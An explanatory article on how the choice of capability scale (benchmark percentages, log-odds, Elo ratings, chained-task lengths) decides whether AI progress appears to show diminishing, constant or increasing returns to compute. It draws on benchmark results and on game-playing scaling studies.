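# Unbounded capability scales: Elo ratings, task time horizons and item-response ability, and what they show about diminishing returns

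## What does it mean to say that capability shows diminishing returns?

A capability scale is a rule for turning an artificial intelligence (AI) system's performance into a number. The most familiar scale is the percentage of questions on a fixed test, or benchmark, that a system answers correctly, and it stops at 100. The formulas for other scales set no maximum. Elo ratings, which come from chess, score players by who beats whom. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, places test-takers' ability and questions' difficulty on the same scale. A task time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. Researchers use all of these scales to study how much capability a developer gains by using more computing power, time or research effort. Their answers differ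 partly because the scales differ.

People often claim that each tenfold increase in training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) brings only a constant or shrinking gain. Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) supports this claim with a chart that OpenAI published for its o1 model. The chart shows o1's accuracy on a hard mathematics competition for high-school students rising in a straight line, but the compute axis is logarithmic, so each further point of accuracy multiplies the compute required by the same factor. The essay adds that compute rose about 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, described the same relation in *Three Observations* (2025), writing that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it.

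Some researchers draw large conclusions from diminishing returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit The Earth* that the returns to raw compute shrink so far that even companies able to scale exponentially faster than everyone else will end up with little advantage. A brief on the same idea from MIT's digital-economy initiative (MIT IDE, 2026) says that each further dollar ultimately provides less and less improvement. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, expects no runaway self-improvement of AI unless someone finds accelerating returns. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson have since qualified their argument. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), which they wrote with two co-authors, shows that the result depends on the metric, and that many metrics with a ceiling are closely related to metrics without one.

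### Logarithms and power laws

Capability shows diminishing returns when equal additions to an input, such as compute, produce smaller and smaller gains in measured capability. If measured capability *y* depends on compute *C* as *y* = *a* + *b* log₁₀ *C*, every tenfold increase in *C* adds the same amount, *b*, to *y*. Going from 1 unit of compute to 10 takes 9 more units, and going from 10 to 100 takes 90 more for the same gain, so the average gain per added unit falls to a tenth.

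Under a power law, *y* = *a* × *C*^*q*, every tenfold increase in compute, *C*, multiplies *y* by the same factor, 10^*q*. If *q* is below 1, each added unit of compute still raises *y* by less than the one before. If *q* is exactly 1, returns are constant, and above 1 they increase. When *q* is small, *y* can grow very slowly. OpenAI's 2020 study of scaling laws related compute to loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Forethought uses the reciprocal of the loss as its measure of accuracy and gets an exponent of 0.05, so halving the loss from 6 to 3 takes about a million times the compute.

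"Diminishing" can refer to the gain per added unit of compute or to the gain per tenfold increase, and people on both sides confuse the two. One can shrink while the other grows. Under a power law with *q* = 0.3, for example, each tenfold increase in compute roughly doubles *y*, so each adds more than the one before, yet the curve flattens throughout on an ordinary compute axis. The definition above concerns added units. The tenfold version is also useful because developers have multiplied their compute year after year. Forethought uses a figure of fourfold yearly growth from the research organisation Epoch AI. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes about 20 months, so a curve plotted per tenfold increase also shows change over time for as long as that growth lasts.

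### Four systems on four scales

Suppose that four successive AI systems, each with ten times the compute of the last, carry out small steps of some kind of work, such as lines of a calculation. In this invented example, the first system gets 90% of the steps right, the second 95%, the third 97.5% and the fourth 98.75%. The table below gives these results in four ways.

| System | Compute | Steps done correctly | Odds of success | Elo lead over a fixed opponent | Chain of steps completed half the time |
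|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 9 | 382 | 6.6 |
| B | 10 | 95% | 19 | 512 | 13.5 |
| C | 100 | 97.5% | 39 | 636 | 27 |
| D | 1,000 | 98.75% | 79 | 759 | 55 |
| Successive gains | | 5, 2.5 and 1.25 points | 10, 20 and 40 | about 130, 125 and 123 | about 7, 14 and 28 |
| Gain per tenfold increase | | halves | doubles | nearly constant | doubles |

Judged by the percentages alone, the technology seems to have little room left to improve. The gain halves with each tenfold increase, and all the increases after system D can together add at most 1.25 points.

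The odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. System A succeeds nine times for every failure, and system D succeeds 79 times. The gains in odds double with each tenfold increase, because the failures halve while the successes hardly change. Anyone who pays for failures, such as a bank that has to correct wrong entries, has good reason to use the odds.

The log-odds, which are the base-10 logarithms of the odds, are 0.95, 1.28, 1.59 and 1.90 for the four systems. Multiplying them by 400 gives the Elo column, if each step is treated as a game that the system wins by getting the step right. The Elo gains barely change, falling from about 130 points to about 123, and they would settle near 120 if the errors kept halving. On this scale, the example shows very nearly logarithmic returns.

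The last column gives the number of steps in a row that a system completes half the time, if each step succeeds or fails independently and one mistake ruins the whole task. System A has a 53% chance of completing six steps in a row and a 48% chance of completing seven, so its figure lies between six and seven. The figure doubles with each tenfold increase in compute. This is a power law with an exponent of about 0.3, and it curves upwards on a chart with a logarithmic compute axis. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) argues from this compounding that small gains in single-step accuracy can produce very large gains in the length of task that a model completes. The arithmetic is only a rough guide, because the same paper found that real models' steps are not independent. The models became less accurate as the steps went on, and they made more errors when their own earlier errors were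 in their context.

Even the chain column shows diminishing returns in the strict sense. Moving from A to B takes 9 extra units of compute and lengthens the chain by about 7 steps, or 0.77 of a step per unit. The gain per unit falls to 0.15 of a step from B to C and 0.03 from C to D. In this table, the choice of column determines whether the gain per tenfold increase in compute shrinks, holds steady or grows.

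The shape of the example has some theoretical support. Under idealised assumptions, Fogelson and Brown's team derive an error rate that falls as a power of compute. The logarithm of (1 / error rate), which engineers know as the number of nines of reliability, then rises in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, as it does for the invented systems. The example's pace is generous, though. Using the exponent from a well-known 2022 scaling study, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that halving the error takes roughly 90 times the training compute, where the table assumes ten. An older projection from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, was more pessimistic still. In it, a billion-dollar version of one model would pass about 80% of its tests and a trillion-dollar version only 90%, which raises the odds of passing from 4 to 9 for a thousand times the money. But compute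 is only one of the inputs. By the time CSET wrote, record pass rates had already exceeded both figures because users had found better ways to apply existing models.

### Relabelling the scores

Each of the last three columns is a monotone transformation of the percentages, which means that it keeps the scores in the same order (D > C > B > A) but may change the distances between them. The distances change here because odds, Elo and chain length all stretch the region near 100%. Going from 90% to 91% raises the odds from 9 to about 10.1, while going from 98% to 99% raises them from 49 to 99. A curve that flattens as it nears 100% therefore becomes straight if the stretching exactly offsets the flattening, and bends upwards if the stretching is stronger.

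The same trick works on scores that aren't percentages. If more compute always gives a higher score, then replacing each system's score with the amount of compute that would produce it is a monotone transformation, and it turns the curve into a straight line. In the example, the four systems then score 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and returns are constant even per added unit of compute. Raising the chain lengths to the fourth power makes them grow as compute to the power 1.2, so returns increase. The order of the four systems gives no ground for ruling out the fourth power of chain length as a measure of capability, though nobody would propose it. The reciprocal of the loss in Forethought's argument is a natural choice, but the order of the systems doesn't require it either.

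After the remark about the logarithm in his post, Altman asserts that the social and economic value of linearly increasing intelligence is "super-exponential". If value were exponential in intelligence, the exponential would cancel the logarithm and value would follow a power law in compute, with an exponent that could be above or below 1. If value grows faster than any exponential, it would eventually grow faster than any power law in compute, so returns to compute, measured in value, would increase. Altman offers no measurements to support his claim about value, so it isn't evidence that returns do increase. But someone who accepts it can consistently believe both that intelligence shows sharply diminishing returns to compute and that the investment is worth making.

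### What a scale must have before its curve means anything

The standard vocabulary for this problem comes from psychology. In the 1930s, a committee of the British Association for the Advancement of Science debated for seven years whether it was possible to measure human sensation, and failed to agree. Stevens (1946) replied in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* by sorting scales according to the transformations that leave them intact.

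On an ordinal scale, only the order of the numbers is meaningful. Stevens's example was the hardness of minerals, where a harder mineral gets a higher number and any other numbers in the same order would work as well. On an interval scale, the differences between numbers are also meaningful, and only the size of the unit and the position of zero are arbitrary. A ratio scale also has a true zero, so "twice as much" makes sense and only the unit is arbitrary.

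Temperature shows the difference between the last two. Water that warms from 10 °C to 20 °C and then to 30 °C rises by two equal amounts, and the rises are also equal in Fahrenheit, where the readings are 50, 68 and 86. But 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C, since 68 is not twice 50; on the Kelvin scale, which starts from absolute zero, the increase is about 3.5%. Squaring the Celsius readings gives 100, 400 and 900, which preserves their order but makes steady warming look like acceleration. The squared numbers no longer match the physical basis of the scale, which Stevens describes as equal intervals of temperature corresponding to equal volumes of expansion in the thermometer. To test other scales, he asks whether their purpose would still be served after squaring or cubing the values. If it would, the scale is not even an interval scale.

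A claim of diminishing returns compares gains, which are differences between scores, so it needs at least an interval scale. On an ordinal scale, the scores can be replaced with any others that keep the same order. Doing so never changes whether D is better than C, but it can change whether the step from C to D was smaller than the step from B to C, so the claim has no definite truth value.

Stevens classed intelligence scales as ordinal, though he thought they were attempts to approximate interval scales. In a later version of his classification, partly reproduced in *S. S. Stevens Revisited*, raw scores are ordinal and standard scores appear under interval scales with a question mark. The scheme has had critics from the start. In *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, Velleman and Wilkinson object to using it to guide statistical software, which they say ignores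 decades of progress in data analysis. Stevens conceded that treating ordinal scores as if they had equal intervals often leads to fruitful results. This dispute is mostly about which statistics an analyst may compute. The arithmetic in the table holds whichever side is right, because relabelling the scores can change the shape of the curve regardless of which statistics are allowed.

The four columns are more than ordinal, however, because each has meaningful units: correct steps per hundred, successes per failure, rating points against a given opponent, and steps in a row. Reading any of them as a measure of capability in general is more doubtful. Fogelson and colleagues observe that researchers often select a metric because it ranks models accurately, and typically do not require the distances between scores to mean anything in particular. The curves differ even among ordinary benchmarks.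 *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested six models with increasing amounts of compute for working on their answers, under one shared protocol. On HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, all six levelled off within 16,000 tokens (the small chunks of text that models process), while on some other benchmarks scores were still rising at the largest budget.

We can ask which column, if any, has units that measure capability itself, as equal expansions of a liquid once marked equal intervals of temperature. We can also ask which column matters for the decision at hand, and this question can have a clear answer even when the first has none. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers who use coding agents. One checks the agent's work every few hours and wants fewer mistakes within that interval. The other wants to hand over the longest task that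 the agent can finish with a tolerable risk of error. If their agents behaved like systems C and D, the first engineer would gain 1.25 percentage points from the upgrade and might not notice it, while the second could hand over tasks twice as long.

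## Why do benchmark percentages flatten?

As models improve, their accuracy on a fixed benchmark usually traces an S. Weak models score about what guessing would give, scores then climb steeply, and strong models bunch together near the top. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, write this shape as a formula:

score = σ(α(*C* − *D*))

Here *C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty and α is a slope. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. With a slope of 1, one more unit of capability raises the score to 73%, and the next three units raise it to 88%, 95% and 98%. The gains shrink from 23 points to 3, although capability rises by the same amount each time.

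Real curves often start above 0% and level off below 100%. As Ho and colleagues note, random guessing gets 25% on questions with four options, and errors in a benchmark can keep scores below 100%. If the answer key is wrong for 5% of the questions, a perfect test-taker scores about 95%. With a guessing floor *g* and a ceiling *u*, the formula becomes *g* + (*u* − *g*) × σ(α(*C* − *D*)).

### How the choice of questions shapes the curve

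The slope α depends on the spread of the questions' difficulties. To see why, suppose a model gets every question right up to its level of ability and misses the rest. Its score is then the share of questions at or below that level. The curve of score against ability is steep where many questions have similar difficulty and flat where there are few questions. The table shows the scores of six imaginary models, each one unit more able than the last, on three imaginary tests of 100 questions.

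| Model | Most questions of middling difficulty | Difficulties evenly spread | Most questions hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 16% | 5% |
| 2 | 10% | 33% | 10% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| 4 | 90% | 67% | 35% |
| 5 | 98% | 84% | 60% |
| 6 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On the first test, progress seems to take off and then stall. On the second it looks steady, and on the third it speeds up. The models are the same in all three columns, so the difference comes entirely from the questions.

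Scores near the top of a benchmark therefore flatten whether the models keep improving at the same pace or slow down. Only a test with enough harder questions can show which is happening.

Researchers call a benchmark saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with higher rates among older ones. Expert-curated benchmarks resisted saturation better, but keeping the test data private made no such difference.

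### FrontierMath: one name, several tests

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of original, very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch added Tier 4, a set of 50 research-level problems, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5% on it, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026). Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro later reached 38%. In May 2026 the record was 48%, held by Google's AI co-mathematician, a system that coordinates AI agents. AgentWiki's *Frontier Math* compares this with a raw score of 19% for the Gemini 3.1 Pro model. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%.

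These scores don't lie on a single curve. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that in November 2025 Epoch AI raised the limit on how much text a model could process per problem tenfold, because models kept reaching it. The problems also changed. When FrontierMath was first released, Epoch estimated that 7% of the problems were faulty, and it repeated that figure in *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. In May 2026, an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, according to a notice on Epoch's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page. The corrected version of 12 June addressed errors in 42%. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 12 corrected and 7 removed problems in Tier 4, which left 43.

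That makes 19 of the original 50 problems faulty. If models could get no credit for those, the maximum score on the old test was about 62%, and the co-mathematician's 48% was more than three-quarters of that. The true maximum was probably somewhat higher, since a model can sometimes pass a flawed problem. Digital Applied (2026), a consultancy's blog, reports Epoch's finding that all models' scores rose after the correction while their rankings stayed similar. The old percentages had therefore ranked the models roughly correctly but misstated the distances between them.

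OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores on the corrected set of 83.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and 97.6% for Astra. Epoch keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 of those, so the only higher score possible is 100%. Epoch has declared the tier saturated. 量子位 explains that some AI system has now solved each problem at least once, which does not mean that one system can solve them all in a single run. OpenAI funded the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4. But when Epoch checked GPT-5.4 Pro for an unfair advantage, the model did better on the problems OpenAI had not seen (55%) than on the others (25%).

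Astra's near-perfect score on Tier 4 does not carry over to harder, unsolved problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and required a computer-checkable proof or disproof of each. Astra scored 3% with a budget of $300 per problem. Whether progress in mathematics looks complete or barely begun therefore depends on which of these two sets of questions a developer tracks.

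### Faulty tests and different software

SWE-bench Verified, which tests AI agents on repairing bugs in real software projects, also has faulty tasks, because some of the automatic tests used to check the repairs are wrong. Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, re-scored released runs and found that neighbouring agents in the top ten differ by less than the tests' errors, which makes even their ranking doubtful. Correcting the errors reordered neighbours no more than deleting a random sixth of each agent's passes did.

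Scoring also causes part of the ceiling. ALE-Bench uses programming-contest problems, and the contest scores separate the top ten agents. When Hu graded the agents only on whether they matched the median human, all ten tied, although nearly half the runs beat that human. In a re-run of Terminal-Bench, another agent benchmark, models with equal pass rates differed more than tenfold on the quantity that the tests discard. A harder pass mark would only move the ceiling, so Hu proposes graded credit based on the logarithm of a ratio.

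A model's score can also depend heavily on the harness, the software that passes information between the model and the test. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small puzzle games without instructions, and its score compares the number of actions a model needs with a human baseline. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which carries forward only the notes that the model saves. Astra scored 99.9% with another harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With this second harness, it scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

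OpenAI had already found a large effect of this kind in July. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3% once the model could keep its earlier reasoning and a summary of what had happened. Under the official harness, it had to work out each game again after every move and gradually lost access to its oldest moves.

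Both of Astra's scores are valid, but they measure different things and should not be mixed. The 62.7% shows how it compares with other models under the same simple conditions, and the 99.9% shows how well it works with software built for it. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared the 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% with 7.8%, which is still a very large gain.

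### When smooth progress looks sudden

Percentages can also make gradual improvement look sudden. In 2022, Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", skills that small models lack and that appear abruptly once models pass a certain size. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the choice of metric could create the jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that scores requiring an exact match jump while the probability the model gives each correct token changes smoothly.

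Suppose the right answer to a question is ten tokens long and a model gets each token right independently with the same probability. Its chance of getting the whole answer right is that probability raised to the tenth power. If successive models get 50%, 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% of tokens right, they get 0.1%, 0.6%, 2.8%, 10.7% and 34.9% of whole answers right. A model that gets 99% of tokens right gets 90% of whole answers right. On a test of 100 such questions, the first two models would probably score 0 or 1, and a reader might conclude that they lacked the skill altogether. If the test gave credit for each correct token, the five models would appear to improve in equal steps.

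Exact-match scores are still useful for tasks where one error makes the whole answer wrong, such as giving a telephone number. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) notes that Schaeffer and colleagues did not object to using such metrics. They argued that if a jump disappears under a continuous metric, its unpredictability came from the scoring.

Some jumps in accuracy remain even when performance is measured on a continuous scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) tested models at intermediate stages of training on two multiple-choice exams, MMLU and C-Eval. It measured accuracy, the probability given to the correct option, and the Brier score, which is based on the squared gaps between predicted probabilities and the truth. All three began to improve only once the training loss had fallen below a threshold. Multiplying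 token probabilities can't explain this result, because the answer to a multiple-choice question is a single letter.

*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the later debate, also reports sudden jumps that remain under continuous scoring. In some cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point fall into two groups, one with the skill and one without. So a sudden rise in a percentage may reflect the scoring or the model, and a good first test is to check it against a finer measure.

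### What is a percentage point worth?

Some critics of benchmark charts argue that the fraction of tasks solved has no natural unit when the tasks are a loose collection, and that better questions and software wouldn't give it one. Benchmark designers choose which tasks to include and how much each counts, and these choices stretch some parts of the scale and compress others. The original FrontierMath had 300 problems, so solving 60 more would add 20 percentage points. That gain could come from a broad advance in mathematics or from a single technique that happens to solve 60 similar problems. On this view, such scores can rank models loosely and show when a model first manages a given task, but they can't show that progress is slowing or that AI is halfway to some goal.

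Even the ranking of models by total score can depend on how many problems each difficulty tier has, because one model may do better on the easier tiers and another on the hardest.

The critics accept measures whose units exist outside the test, such as the length of a task, the working time AI saves people, or an agent's profits. They also accept measures whose units belong to the activity itself, such as Elo ratings in a game, though these may be little evidence of anything beyond the game. A test made of carefully sampled tasks from a well-defined body of work may also qualify, particularly if its scores predict results in practice.

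Percentages carry useful information. Their defenders argue that schools and employers already rely on the share of correct answers in exams, and that it sorts people into jobs tolerably well. But sorting people requires only the order of their scores. A model's score has a clearer meaning when it is given as the percentage of humans the model beats, though this scale also ends at 100.

If a curve has been straight for years, extending it may predict the next score well, whatever the units mean. But an analyst who chose the scale because it put past results on a straight line can't cite the straightness as evidence that capability grows steadily.

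### Log-odds as a repair

The simplest way to undo the S-curve is to convert scores to log-odds. If a score follows the formula of Ho and colleagues, its natural log-odds equal α(*C* − *D*), which rises in a straight line with capability. In the table above, the first five models gain 8, 40, 40 and 8 points on the test with mostly middling questions. In base-10 log-odds, the gains are 0.74, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.74, which is much closer to the models' equal steps in capability. On the evenly spread test, the conversion makes the result slightly worse, because it turns equal gains into 0.41, 0.31, 0.31 and 0.41. A unit of ability also raises log-odds two to three times as much on the first test as on the second, so log-odds from different benchmarks aren't comparable until someone estimates their slopes.

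Ho and colleagues checked how well the log-odds of single benchmarks predict the logarithm of models' time horizons. For GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the fit had an *R*² of 0.75, accounting for about three-quarters of the variation. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but on only about ten models. The median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62, and the value for SWE-bench Verified was negative, meaning the prediction did worse than guessing the average. A score that combined many benchmarks reached 0.85. The log-odds of a single benchmark can therefore predict time horizons well, but how well varies widely between benchmarks.

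Faulty answer keys distort results most near 100% accuracy, where converting percentages to Elo should help most. Suppose that 2% of a test's questions are faulty and always marked wrong, and that the four systems from the first section score 90% to 98.75% on the rest, as before. Their recorded scores fall to 88.2%, 93.1%, 95.6% and 96.8%. The Elo gains between them, which were about 130, 125 and 123 points, shrink to 103, 81 and 58. Nearly constant returns now appear to diminish sharply, and even a system that answered every sound question correctly would gain only 85 more points.

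An analyst who knows the ceiling can correct for it by replacing the odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), with *p*/(*u* − *p*), where *u* is the ceiling. For the fourth system, the true ceiling of 98% gives the correct odds of 79. Assuming a ceiling of 99% roughly halves the odds to 43, and assuming 97% raises them about fivefold to 430. Estimates of the ceiling can shift by much more than one point, as when Epoch's estimate of the faulty share of FrontierMath rose from 7% to 42%.

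Near the top of a small test, a single problem can change the odds a lot. On the 41 private problems of Tier 4, a model that solves 39 has odds of 19.5, one that solves 40 has odds of 40, and one that solves all 41 has infinite odds. The choice of harness can matter as much as the last few problems. If Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores were success rates, the change of harness would have added about 2.8 to its base-10 log-odds, almost as much as the rise from 5% to 97.6% on Tier 4 over 14 months.

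## What does an Elo rating measure, and how does it grow with compute?

Converting a benchmark score to log-odds treats each question as an opponent that a model either beats or loses to. An Elo rating applies the same idea to real opponents. The physicist Arpad Elo developed the system for chess, and researchers now also use it for game-playing programs and language models. Only the difference between two ratings has meaning, because it predicts how the two players will score against each other.

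### From game results to playing strength

Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, give the standard formula. A player with rating *r* who meets an opponent with rating *s* has an expected score of

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*s* − *r*)/400))

A win counts as 1, a draw as ½ and a loss as 0. Two players with equal ratings each have an expected score of 50%. A lead of 100 points raises the stronger player's expected score to 64%, a lead of 200 to 76%, 400 to 91% and 800 to 99%. In the traditional system, a player's rating changes after every game by a fixed multiple of the difference between their actual and expected scores. If the multiple is 20, a player gains 10 points for beating an equal but less than 2 for beating someone rated 400 points lower.

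The formula rests on a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Their model gives each player a positive number, the playing strength. When a player of strength *a* meets one of strength *b*, the expected score is the player's share of the combined strength:

*E* = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

The odds, *E*/(1 − *E*), equal *a*/*b*. A player three times as strong as another has odds of 3 to 1 and an expected score of 75%. (With draws, these are odds on points rather than on wins.) The two formulas agree if each rating is 400 times the base-10 logarithm of the strength, so a lead of 400 points means ten times the strength.

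In Stevens's terms, Elo is an interval scale, because adding 1,000 points to everyone's rating doesn't change any predictions. Playing strength is a ratio scale, because a player with zero strength loses to everybody and doubling a player's strength doubles their odds of beating any opponent.

### Why a straight line in Elo is a power law

Suppose that a player's rating starts at a level *k* and gains *c* points with every tenfold increase in compute, *C*:

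*r* = *k* + *c* log₁₀ *C*

Since the rating is 400 times the logarithm of the strength, the strength is *a* = 10^(*r*/400). Putting the first equation into the second gives

*a* = 10^(*k*/400) × 10^((*c*/400) × log₁₀ *C*)

Ten to the power log₁₀ *C* is just *C*, so the last factor equals *C*^(*c*/400). The factor before it doesn't depend on compute. Calling it *K*, we get

*a* = *K* × *C*^(*c*/400)

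Strength therefore follows a power law in compute with exponent *c*/400. When two players differ only in compute, *K* cancels, and one player's odds against the other equal the ratio of their compute raised to that exponent.

If strength grows as a power of compute, an exponent of 1 corresponds to a gain of 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute. Returns in strength are diminishing if the gain is smaller than that and increasing if it is larger. Elo plotted against the logarithm of compute is a straight line in either case, so readers need the slope to tell which kind of returns a game shows.

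### Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured this slope for Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing tokens on a rhombic board and the first to connect their own two sides wins. Jones trained about 200 models on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 with AlphaZero, an algorithm that trains a neural network through self-play with the help of a search through possible moves. The networks ranged from a single neuron to eight layers of 1,024 neurons. Jones saved snapshots of the agents during training and had every pair for the same board size play 1,024 games. The best agents matched MoHex, a program that plays perfectly on boards of these sizes. Jones set the rating of perfect play to zero, so weaker agents have negative ratings.

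For each amount of training compute, Jones then took the highest rating that any agent had reached. On every board, this rating stayed at the level of random play until compute passed a threshold, then rose linearly with the logarithm of compute until it reached perfect play. The rise began at higher compute on larger boards, and each step up in board size raised the compute needed for perfect play about sevenfold.

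Ratings rose by about 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, which multiplies the odds of winning by about 18 and gives an exponent of 1.25. Neumann and Gros estimate the exponent at about 1.3. If one unit of compute gives a strength of 1, ten units give 18 and a hundred give 316. The first nine added units raise strength by an average of 1.9 each and the next 90 by 3.3 each, so returns to compute increase on this measure.

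The slope describes the effect of training compute alone, with the amount of search during play held fixed. More training can substitute for search, and vice versa. On the 9×9 board, an agent with ten times the training compute needed about one-fifteenth as much search to reach the same rating, until search could not be reduced any further.

Jones sums up the slope as a rule that an agent with twice its opponent's compute wins about two-thirds of the time. A simple game gives the same result. Each player draws one random number per unit of compute, and the highest number wins. If one player draws 20 numbers and the other 10, each of the 30 is equally likely to be the highest, so the first player wins with probability 20/30. In general, a player's chance of winning is its share of the total compute, which is the Bradley–Terry formula with compute in place of strength.

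Jones suggests that Hex may work similarly, with each agent having a pool of strategies in proportion to its compute and the agent with the better pick winning. Jones regards the match as a coincidence until someone finds it in other games, and it isn't exact. The random-number game has an exponent of 1, or 400 Elo points per tenfold increase in compute, compared with 500 points in Hex. An agent with twice its opponent's compute therefore wins 67% of random-number games and 70% of Hex games. The gap grows with the compute ratio, and a hundredfold advantage gives odds of 100 to 1 in the random-number game and about 316 to 1 in Hex.

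### Connect Four and Pentago

Neumann and Gros also used AlphaZero, on two other games, Connect Four and Pentago. In Connect Four, players drop tokens into an upright grid and try to line up four. In Pentago, they try to line up five and rotate a quarter of the board at the end of every turn. Neumann and Gros trained each kind of agent six times from different random starts, then rated a pool of 1,326 agents for Connect Four and 714 for Pentago. The best ratings again rose in a straight line against the logarithm of compute, but the exponent was only 0.55 in both games, or 220 points per tenfold increase in compute.

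Here ten times the compute multiplies the odds by 3.5, and doubling it gives an expected score of 59%. As compute goes from 1 to 10 to 100, strength goes from 1 to 3.5 to 12.6, so the average gain per added unit of compute falls from 0.28 to 0.10. Returns on this scale therefore diminish, although they increased in Hex.

Neumann and Gros don't know why the exponents differ so much. They mention two possible causes, the games themselves and the design of the networks, since they kept the number of layers fixed while Jones increased depth and width together. Training both designs on one game would help decide between these explanations. The exponent also depends on which resource is scaled. When compute was plentiful and only network size varied, it was 0.88 for Connect Four and 0.87 for Pentago.

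### Sixty years of chess programs

The same kind of straight line can also seem discouraging. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the ratings of computer players with the power of their hardware, using chess programs from 1957 to 2019 and Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more rating points in chess and 246 in Go. They conclude that linear improvement takes an exponential increase in computing power.

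Those slopes correspond to power laws in strength with exponents of about 0.6, by the derivation above. The table compares them with the other results. Its figures for Hex, Connect Four and Pentago are for training compute, while those for chess and Go are for the machine's power during play.

| Game | Elo points per tenfold compute | Exponent | Odds multiply by | Expected score with twice the compute | Compute needed for ten times the odds |
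|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hex | 500 | 1.25 | 18 | 70% | 6 times |
| Drawing random numbers | 400 | 1 | 10 | 67% | 10 times |
| Go | 246 | 0.62 | 4.1 | 60% | 42 times |
| Chess | 242 | 0.61 | 4.0 | 60% | 45 times |
| Connect Four and Pentago | 220 | 0.55 | 3.5 | 59% | 66 times |

Thompson and colleagues also report much smaller exponents, of 0.05 for both chess and Go, which they got by taking the logarithm of the Elo rating itself. They compare these with estimates of 0.25 to 0.4 for the effect of physical capital on national output. But an exponent calculated this way depends on where the Elo scale puts its zero. Raising a program from 2,000 to 2,242 points with ten times the compute gives an exponent of 0.05. If every chess rating were 10,000 points higher, the same improvement would run from 12,000 to 12,242 and the exponent would be below 0.01, with the same game results. The exponent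 of 0.6 for playing strength doesn't change when the scale shifts. But it can't be compared with national output either, because nobody has shown that winning odds in chess and output in dollars have matching units.

Thompson and colleagues' argument about cost doesn't depend on the small exponents. For decades, chips became cheaper fast enough that designers could buy ten times the computing power for less than ten times the price. If that progress stops, each further 242 points will cost ten times as much as the last, and Thompson and colleagues expect few buyers to find this attractive. The cost is the same whether the vertical axis shows the gain as 242 points or as four times the odds against every rival. A developer who needs to overtake one particular rival may find the odds more useful, but may still decide that the price is too high.

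The chess and Go slopes are also less certain as measures of what compute does. Jones held the algorithm fixed, as did Neumann and Gros, whereas chess programmers improved their algorithms over the same decades in which they got faster machines. Computing power accounts for 88% of the variation in ratings in the chess regression, but a regression can't easily separate the effects of two things that rose together. Thompson and colleagues themselves cite an estimate that a modern chess program could have played at the level of the world champion Garry Kasparov on an ordinary 1994 computer. On the other hand, the builders of Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov, expected about 200 points from each tenfold increase in its speed, which isn't far from the chess slope of 242. For Go, computing power accounts for only 49% of the variation.

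### Is Elo unbounded?

The formula sets no upper limit on ratings, but the game itself may. In all three AlphaZero games, the straight line ended at perfect play. Neumann and Gros confirmed this for Connect Four by playing their agents against a solver, a program that calculates the best move, and the largest agents came within ten points of it. In Pentago, the large agents also came close to the strength of a near-perfect opponent, which played its early moves from a four-terabyte database of best moves. Perfect play has a finite rating because weaker players sometimes find the right moves too, and when they do, even a perfect opponent can't do better against them.

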